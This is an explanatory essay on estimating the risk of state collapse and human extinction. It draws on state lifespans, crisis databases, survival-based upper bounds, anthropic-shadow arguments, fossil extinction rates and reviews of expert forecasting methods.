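In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp puts the average lifespan of states at 326 years and that of the largest states at 155. He uses "Goliath" to mean a society that an elite rules by domination. He argues that farming made Goliaths possible because rulers could seize stored grain, control the best weapons and tax farmers who couldn't easily move away, and that inequality then grew and elites fought over the gains. He expects people in the most oppressive societies to benefit most from collapse, and thinks Somalis were better off without their dictatorship even while warlords fought for power.

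MOROS doesn't yet include the reason each state ended, so the lifespans don't show that inequality was the cause, and Kemp's explanation depends on his reading of individual histories. Other mechanisms could also produce large states that don't last. Bennett (2022) simulated Old World states in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*. About 30% fell to internal crises and their neighbours annexed the rest, but the largest empires all fell to internal crises, since few rivals could conquer them. In the simulation, a crisis came when a growing elite ran out of positions to fill. This mechanism overlaps with Kemp's account of elites in conflict, but it doesn't require large states to be more oppressive than small ones.

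Stephen Harold Riggins's review of Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* in Peace Magazine (2026) praises the history but argues that Kemp exaggerates the harm done by inequality and says little about the culture that gives people's lives meaning. Riggins finds the part about the future weakest. Kemp writes there that the modern world is simply an intensification of the past, but according to Riggins he also contradicts this. If the modern world differs in kind, the lifespans of ancient states are a poor guide to it. Kirkus Reviews was much more favourable and called the book "invigorating".

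### From an average lifespan to a probability

If the hazard rate is constant, it equals 1/L, where L is the average lifespan in years, and the chance that a state ends within t years is 1 − e^(−t/L). For L = 326, the hazard rate is about 0.31% a year and the chance that a state ends within a century is 26%. For L = 155, the figures are 0.65% and 48%. Resilience, drawing on an article by Kemp and colleagues, gives an average lifespan of about 200 years, which implies a 39% chance of ending within a century. The averages of 200 and 326 may differ because they come from different versions of the data, since a list that ignores changes of dynasty will contain longer-lived states.

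Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk depends on a state's age, which undermines this calculation. As an illustration, suppose the hazard rate rises in a straight line from zero to 0.43% a year over two centuries and then stays there. The average lifespan is still 326 years, but a new state has only a 10% chance of ending in its first century. A state that survives the first century has a 28% chance of ending in the second, and a 35% chance in each later century it reaches. The constant-hazard figure of 26% is then far too high for a new state and somewhat too low for an old one.

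A forecaster applying such a curve to a modern country would need to know the country's age, which depends on what counts as the same state. France is more than a thousand years old if the kingdom and its successors count as one state, but its present constitution dates from 1958. Modern states also end for different reasons than premodern ones did. If neighbours annexed most premodern states, as in Bennett's simulation, the old hazard rates largely measure the risk of conquest, and very few states have disappeared that way since 1945.

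The age pattern may also differ. *Cliophysics* finds that many modern African political systems have a U-shaped failure rate, which starts high, falls, and later rises again. It counts changes of political system, so its results aren't directly comparable with Scheffer's. But applying the premodern curve to a new government would mean assuming that its first years are its safest, and in many of these countries the first years were among the most dangerous.

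According to Peace Magazine, Kemp also has a more recent count, in which 50 of the 202 states that existed in 1816 have since disappeared, 35 of them violently. If so, the risk has been about 13% per century, half of what the 326-year average implies. The 202 may include states founded after 1816, which would have had less time to disappear, so the risk may be somewhat higher. The figure is an average over states as different as Hawaii and the Ottoman Empire, so it is not a forecast for any particular country.

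### What happened in 168 crises

Lifespans also leave out the crises that states survived. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) present the Crisis Database, which uniformly describes 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age. They built it because earlier writers had concentrated on a few famous cases, such as Rome. They found that the crises' consequences were largely unpredictable and uncorrelated with one another, and concluded that there was no "typical" crisis. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, they also reported that a society's size, religion, administration and date didn't predict the consequences.

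*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) summarises the preprint's figures. A crisis is a period when unrest or failing institutions seem to be on the rise compared with the previous fifty years or so. Of the 250 cases drawn from historians' suggestions and the literature, 168 had enough data to analyse. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some lasted less than a year and others more than 200. About half involved a civil war, while only about 5% ended in some kind of collapse. Crises were as severe in 1850 as in 1000 BC. They were slightly more severe in the second half of a state's life, which is weakly consistent with Scheffer's finding about ageing states.

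If the consequences really are uncorrelated, a forecaster who learns that a country is heading for civil war shouldn't raise the estimated chance of an epidemic or a coup there. That would be surprising, because armies spread disease and civil wars are often about who rules. Missing data may explain part of the apparent lack of correlation. Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, which contains the database's individual entries, marks nine of fifteen harmful outcomes as unknown for the collapse of Tiwanaku, a state in the Andes, around AD 1000. Nobody can tell from ruined buildings whether a ruler was assassinated. If researchers treat unrecorded events as ones that didn't happen, real links between outcomes will look weaker and prehistoric crises will look milder.

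The individual entries also show that the end of a state can be a poor guide to what happened to its people. When the Zapotec state centred on Monte Albán, in southern Mexico, broke up in the tenth century, 15 to 20 smaller states replaced it and often fought one another, yet the valley's population rose to its highest level up to then. The Western Han dynasty ended in AD 9 after a regent had an emperor poisoned and put down several uprisings. A historian counting dynasties would record the end of one of China's great empires, but Seshat lists no fall in population for that crisis.

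### "No typical crisis" and "the vast majority"

Two months after the paper came out, some of the same researchers described the data in much darker terms. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026), a brief for policymakers, reported that the "vast majority" of cases led to massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or even complete collapse.

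This can be true even if no crisis is typical. Suppose 50% of crises involve a civil war, 40% mass death, 40% the failure of major institutions and 5% a collapse, and that these outcomes are independent. (Only the figures for civil war and collapse come from the database.) The chance of at least one of them is then 83%, although three of the four happen in fewer than half of crises. A reader could easily miss that collapse, the worst outcome on the brief's list, is about a tenth as common as civil war.

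Only about half of the crises involved a civil war. That is harder to reconcile with another sentence in the brief, which says that unchecked inequality leads in "almost every instance" to violent unrest, devastating civil war and widespread misery. The brief also calls societies that avoided the worst outcomes "rare". The sentence can be right about civil war only if inequality was under control in many of the crises that didn't involve one.

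The share of bad outcomes also depends on which crises are in the database. Suppose 140 of the 168 cases ended badly, which is 83%. If historians overlooked another 150 crises that ended without disaster, the true share would be 44%. FJehn suspects that minor crises are missing because historians overlooked them. *CRISES AVERTED* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that crises which never became disasters are hard to identify. It mentions a dispute between ruling families in eighth-century Indonesia that stayed so peaceful that many historians don't consider it a crisis.

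*Crises Averted* examines four societies that got through a crisis with relatively little damage: early Republican Rome, England in the early nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II and the United States in the Progressive Era. It compares crises to a ginkgo leaf, with the similar pressures that lead to them as the narrow stem and their varied outcomes as the broad blade. The pressures are falling living standards, too many people competing for elite positions, and a state short of money. This model makes the three publications broadly consistent, since crises could have typical causes without having typical outcomes. But a database that starts from crises can't test whether these pressures usually lead to one. Researchers would also need a sample of calm periods to see how often the same pressures built up and no crisis followed.

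The brief uses the four societies to draw lessons for modern governments, such as reducing inequality and strengthening the state. The researchers selected on the outcome, choosing these societies because they had escaped the worst. To judge whether such reforms work, they would also need to know how often governments tried similar ones and fell anyway. FJehn reports that across the whole database, the severity of a crisis was not correlated with the amount of reform. If reform reliably softened crises, the milder ones should have had more of it, unless severe crises also led to reform and the two effects cancelled out.

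Early Rome also had advantages that reformers now lack. Constant wars with its neighbours gave the ruling families a reason to keep ordinary soldiers loyal, and victories supplied land for poor farmers. Whether these crises count as averted depends on how long a period the historian considers. Rome's settlement held for more than a century, until the murder of the reformer Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BC began a hundred years of intermittent civil war. In Russia, revolutionaries killed Alexander II in 1881, and the monarchy fell in 1917.

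In 2010 Peter Turchin, a member of the group, predicted that 2020 would bring a host of crises in Europe, North America and other rich regions, a forecast that *Crises Averted* calls "lamentably accurate". This is some evidence for the theory, since he named the year a decade ahead, but it is weak because it is a single success on a loosely defined event. One of the largest shocks of 2020 was also a new virus, which the theory doesn't predict.

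### Famous collapses and the people who survived them

Many archaeologists object to the word "collapse" because it suggests that a people disappeared. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) note in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* that sudden breaks in the archaeological evidence may often reflect a transformation of society rather than a fall in population. People may lose faith in old rituals and rulers and move elsewhere. According to Seshat, the people of Tiwanaku spread out to better farmland rather than dying out when the climate dried. Pueblo and Maya communities still exist.

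People may still have suffered. In the Copán valley, one of the centres of the Classic Maya, the population fell from about 28,000 in the late 700s to about 15,000 by 900. Some of the missing people probably moved away, but archaeologists can't tell how many from ruins alone. The objection is strongest against writers who infer mass death from an abandoned capital, and weaker where archaeologists have estimated a whole region's population.

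Concentrating on famous collapses also distorts beliefs about their causes. In *Navigating polycrisis*, Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) point out that other cities in the Maya region thrived under the same drought that writers often blame for the fall of the Maya, and that the Mughal Empire, Ptolemaic Egypt and medieval Japan all overcame severe droughts. The Tang dynasty in China and the Romanovs in Russia fell without any major environmental shock.

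### Has a global economy ever collapsed?

No worldwide economy has ever collapsed, so none of these databases contains such a case. Davies (2024), in *From Regions to the World*, observes that severe crises have historically been confined to parts of the planet, even when a worldwide natural event caused several at once. The closest precedent may be the breakdown of the network of trading kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean over several decades around 1177 BC, though Egypt and the Phoenician cities survived. After the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half preserved its laws and much of its learning for another thousand years. If every region failed together, there would be no surviving region to take in refugees, send food or preserve knowledge.

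Peace Magazine reports that Kemp puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at 20% to 50%, and thinks such a collapse might be permanent. He can't have derived this from the lifespans of states. If 200 states each had an independent 26% chance of ending within a century, about 52 would end, and the chance of even half ending would be negligible. The risk of a global collapse therefore depends almost entirely on how strongly one state's failure would bring down others, which a list of start and end dates doesn't measure.

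Kemp and his colleagues cite the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and Covid-19 as signs that modern connections amplify shocks. Both spread quickly across borders, but neither caused a state to collapse. Governments could print money, borrow, and buy vaccines from one another. It is unclear how many governments would have to fail before the rest could no longer do so.

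## Inferring extinction risk from human survival so far

Human extinction has never happened, so forecasters have to estimate its risk from indirect evidence: how long humans have survived, how often other species have died out, and how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger.

Extrapolating from smaller disasters gives an extinction risk that is hard to reconcile with humanity's long survival. Since 1500, disasters that kill 1% of humanity within a decade have had about a 2% chance of happening each year, and those with ten times the toll seem to be about a tenth as frequent. If that pattern held up to a toll of 100%, the yearly extinction risk would be 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, humans would have had less than a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of surviving 200,000 years. Either the pattern stops holding well before extinction, or the world since 1500 has been far more dangerous than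 the one our ancestors lived in.

### The survival bound

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used how long humans have survived to set an upper bound on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including undiscovered ones. They started from roughly 200,000-year-old fossils of modern humans in Ethiopia.

If the chance of extinction is r each year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − r)^200,000, or about e^(−200,000r) when r is small. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ruled out any r that would make surviving that long less likely than one in a million. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so r can be at most 13.8/200,000 = 0.000069, which is about 1 in 14,000 a year, or 0.7% a century.

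One in a million is a very cautious threshold. If a forecaster instead rules out any r that makes survival less likely than one in ten, the limit is 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. Dating humanity's origin to more than 200,000 years ago lowers the limit further.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Highest yearly risk (one-in-a-million threshold) | Highest yearly risk (one-in-ten threshold) |
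|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 255,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because, although the genus has survived for two million years, every species in it except ours has died out.

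If the forecaster considered every value of r equally likely before looking at the record, the one-in-ten threshold means a 90% chance that the true risk is below the limit. A forecaster who began with good reason to expect a high risk should be less confident of that.

Records of particular hazards mostly fit the bound. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are the borderline case. One estimate is that eruptions ejecting more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that this rate exceeds their most cautious limit, 1 in 14,000, but it is slightly below it. The rate does exceed the one-in-ten limit, so most such eruptions can't be fatal to humanity. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about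 74,000 years ago was the largest of the past two million years, and people in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it.

The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over the whole period. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and the same calculation over that period rules out only yearly risks above about 2.8% at the one-in-ten threshold and 16% at one in a million. There is no survival record for a technology that nobody has built yet.

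Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made extinction risks are probably larger than natural ones. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one in a thousand nuclear wars would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year.

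### Old hazards and a new civilisation

Baum (2022) argues in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that our ancestors' survival is weak evidence of how modern civilisation would cope with natural hazards, because the people exposed to a hazard can change even when the hazard does not. Baum works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank.

Solar storms are his clearest example. One disrupted telegraphs in 1859, and estimates of the frequency of storms that strong range from once a century to once every 500 years. Even at the lowest rate, humans have lived through about 400 such storms, nearly all harmless because there was no electrical equipment to damage. A similar storm today could disable power grids and satellites. In 1967 a weaker one interfered with an American missile-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before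 an attack.

Small asteroids could cause similar confusion. Every few years or decades, one explodes with about the force of a nuclear weapon. Baum found seven cases between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid or meteor prompted some military reaction. Hunter-gatherers would have seen such an explosion as a flash in the sky, but a nuclear power might mistake it for an attack and retaliate.

Baum also argues that a prehistoric disease could have killed one isolated group and left no trace, while the same disease today could spread worldwide. He concludes that the survival record is consistent even with a high risk of extinction from natural pandemics. That is true only if modern conditions have made the danger much worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old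 risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 using their lowest limit on the old risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

The objection is much stronger for the collapse of civilisation. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and the survival of people who had no electricity or international trade is poor evidence about societies that depend on both. Baum thinks a collapse could matter nearly as much as extinction if the survivors never recovered.

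He also describes a formula for estimating the annual chance of a failure that has never happened, which is 1/(3n) after n years without one. It gives about 1 in 600,000 for natural extinction and, for the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and his paper, about 1 in 230 for extinction by nuclear war. The nuclear figure is high because the record is short, and in 1946 the formula would have given 1 in 3. The difference between the two figures therefore reflects how much less we know about nuclear risk and is very little evidence of how large that risk is.

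### Does survival bias the record?

Only survivors can count past catastrophes, so the past might look safer than it was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates this with a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving.

Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. An eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, 550 planets still have people, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 50%, 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier, and if an eruption always kills everyone, no survivor finds one in the record. Ćirković and colleagues call this range of unobservable disasters the anthropic shadow. They conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from history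 for events that would certainly wipe us out.

The effect would matter most for dangers that scientists study mainly through traces on Earth, such as asteroid craters and volcanic ash. It would matter less for stray black holes, because astronomers can look for those elsewhere in the galaxy. Physicists had argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays strike the Earth and Moon with even more energy and both still exist. Ćirković and colleagues apply the effect to this argument too, replying that nobody would be alive to notice if cosmic rays had destroyed them.

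Thomas accepts the arithmetic but thinks it leaves out half of the evidence. Long survival is evidence that deadly events are rare. Suppose people have survived 110 periods and find ten eruptions in the record. If P is the chance of an eruption in each period, the probability of that particular history is P¹⁰ × (1 − P)¹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰. The last factor, the chance of surviving all ten eruptions, doesn't depend on P, so it doesn't affect which value of P fits best. That value is 1/11, the observed frequency.

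Correcting the estimate upwards by a factor of 5.5 would make P one half. But then the chance of surviving 110 periods would be about 1 in 10²⁸, compared with 1 in 12,000 if P is 1/11. The few survivors in a very dangerous world would see a misleadingly calm past, but a past this long is good evidence that we aren't in such a world.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. She would still exist if an eruption had killed everyone here, so her observations have no survivorship problem. She would estimate P from the observed frequency. A person on Earth with the same records has the same evidence about volcanoes, so Thomas thinks the two should reach the same estimate. An earlier post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar point about a planet where past catastrophes affect the colour of the sky. Once its inhabitants know the history of catastrophes, they can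 learn nothing more about the risk from the colour.

In this argument, Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the ordinary way, without first asking how likely they were to exist or to be one person rather than another. Philosophers disagree about this assumption, and he expects it to be controversial. If he is right, the Earth's survival of cosmic rays is good evidence that colliders are safe after all.

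The dispute makes little difference to the survival bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models in which a species takes time to become capable of studying its own past. In the simplest model, that ability arises by chance at a constant rate, and the bias raises the one-in-ten limit from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000. The effect is small because people who survived despite a high extinction rate would usually have developed science early, and so would have a short history to look back on.

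The bias could be severe only if science almost always took about 200,000 years to appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas argues that even a fixed delay wouldn't matter, because a species that needs 200,000 safe years to develop science, and gets them, has still learned that extinction is rare.

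### Which species are like us?

Fossils suggest that a species has, on average, about a one in a million chance of dying out each year, or 0.01% a century. Estimates for mammals range from 0.023 to 1.8 in a million a year, all well below the upper limit inferred from human survival.

Extinction rates have at times been far above their average over millions of years. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread around the world, most large mammal species outside Africa died out. At the background rate, only about 4% of species would have disappeared in that time. Climate change contributed, but the losses were lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. Losing half of all species over 40,000 years is a rate of about 0.17% a century, some 17 times the background rate, and the rate was higher wherever the losses happened over a shorter time.

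Species are again going extinct quickly. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* estimates that about 543 vertebrate species have been lost since 1900. At a background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, only nine of the 29,400 species in the study would be expected to disappear between 1900 and 2050.

Humans could belong to several of these reference classes. We are mammals with large bodies and long generations, which tend to raise the risk of extinction, but we also live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and number more than eight billion. The median species of hominin (humans and their extinct relatives) survived for about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record, which again implies a yearly extinction risk of around one in a million. However, our ancestors probably drove some of these species to extinction.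 Some fossil species also vanish from the record because they evolved into others, which is not the kind of extinction people worry about.

These reference classes give similar estimates of extinction risk in ordinary times but very different ones when a powerful new competitor arrives. The large mammals of the Americas had survived for a very long time before people arrived, but that record did not predict how they would fare afterward. A forecaster who thinks advanced AI would be such a competitor has a reason to use the class with the worse survival record. The fossil record can't settle whether AI would behave like one, which is the point in dispute.

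### From collapse to extinction

Baum's examples mostly threaten civilisation first, so the extinction risk depends on what happens to the survivors. Luisa Rodriguez's research for the Forethought Foundation examined whether three imagined catastrophes would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction as a direct result |
|---|---|---|---|
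| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She expects leftover food and supplies to last some survivors between a year and a decade. During this "grace period" they could learn to farm, fish or hunt. She estimates that as few as 100 to 1,000 people could repopulate the Earth, and that extinction becomes more likely than survival only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

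Rodriguez's main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and humans would go extinct only if every group died out. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. That chance rises to 45% with 80 groups of 100,000 and 92% with eight groups of a million, but she doesn't believe that groups so large would each have a 99% chance of dying out.

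The weakest assumption is that the groups' fates are independent. If there is a 1% chance that a single cause would kill every group, such as a disease that reaches them all or a winter that outlasts every food store, the chance of extinction is at least 1%, however many groups there are. That is thirty times the 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez warns that correlation would make her figures too low, but she replies that few catastrophes affect the whole world equally. A nuclear winter, for example, might stop farming in the Northern Hemisphere but not everywhere in the Southern.

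Survivors might also lack the necessary skills. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for generations, because they didn't know how to hunt there. Rodriguez replies that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers. This is a good reply for the first scenario but a weaker one for the others, where the climate might have changed where they farm.

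She is less sure about the third scenario. Small groups might avoid each other for fear of infection and become too inbred, or a run of droughts and storms might kill them. She notes that a small population can recover, since some ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. But those 350 lived among much larger populations with working farms and markets, which the last survivors of a catastrophe wouldn't have.

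Rodriguez calls the work a first step. For the section on living without modern food, water and power, she spent five to ten hours on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. She also leaves out a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation, either of which could still lead to extinction. Even if people survived, they might not recover, and there is no record of people rebuilding a worldwide industrial economy from ruins. Bostrom and Ord have briefly argued that survivors would very probably rebuild civilisation, while a more detailed analysis by Baum and colleagues was less hopeful.

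### How much weight the estimates can bear

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about catastrophes that could end civilisation or humanity. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Beard and his colleagues rated simple extrapolation from historical data low for rigour and for its handling of uncertainty, but considered it easy to use.

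Two teams in the review used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. A formula can make an estimate easier to check, but the result still depends on the inputs people choose.

Beard and colleagues rated purely philosophical arguments lowest. The best known is the doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random pick from all the humans who will ever live. A random person is unlikely to be among the first 5%, so the total number of humans probably won't exceed twenty times the number born so far. Depending on their assumptions, people have used such arguments to infer anything from a less than 2.5% chance that humanity will end within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it will end within a century.

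They preferred structured methods of questioning experts, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read each other's anonymous reasons and then revise. David Manheim used a related approach to ask infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first the specialists tended to dismiss it as impossible. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't happen, then asked what such a disease would have to be like. After that, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time, which is a reason other people can examine.

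Better questioning can't replace feedback on whether forecasts were right, though. Researchers can weight experts by how well they have predicted other things, but nobody knows whether skill at forecasting next year's events carries over to forecasting extinction. Most of the 2022 tournament's forecasts of long-term risks won't be scored for decades.

ÓhÉigeartaigh judges natural extinction risk to be extremely low and human-made risk far more uncertain. He notes that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, with one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. Experts surveyed in 2008 put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19%.

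The two figures are similar but measure different things, because Ord's includes disasters that humanity survives but never recovers from. They also aren't independent, since Ord worked at the same Oxford institute as the survey's organisers. Critics think some of Ord's figures are too high, and he says they are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

A risk of one in six per century is about 150 times the limit on natural risk at the one-in-ten threshold. Almost all of it therefore comes from judgements about technologies with little or no track record. An estimate of one in sixty or one in three would also be consistent with the fossil record and the history of human survival.
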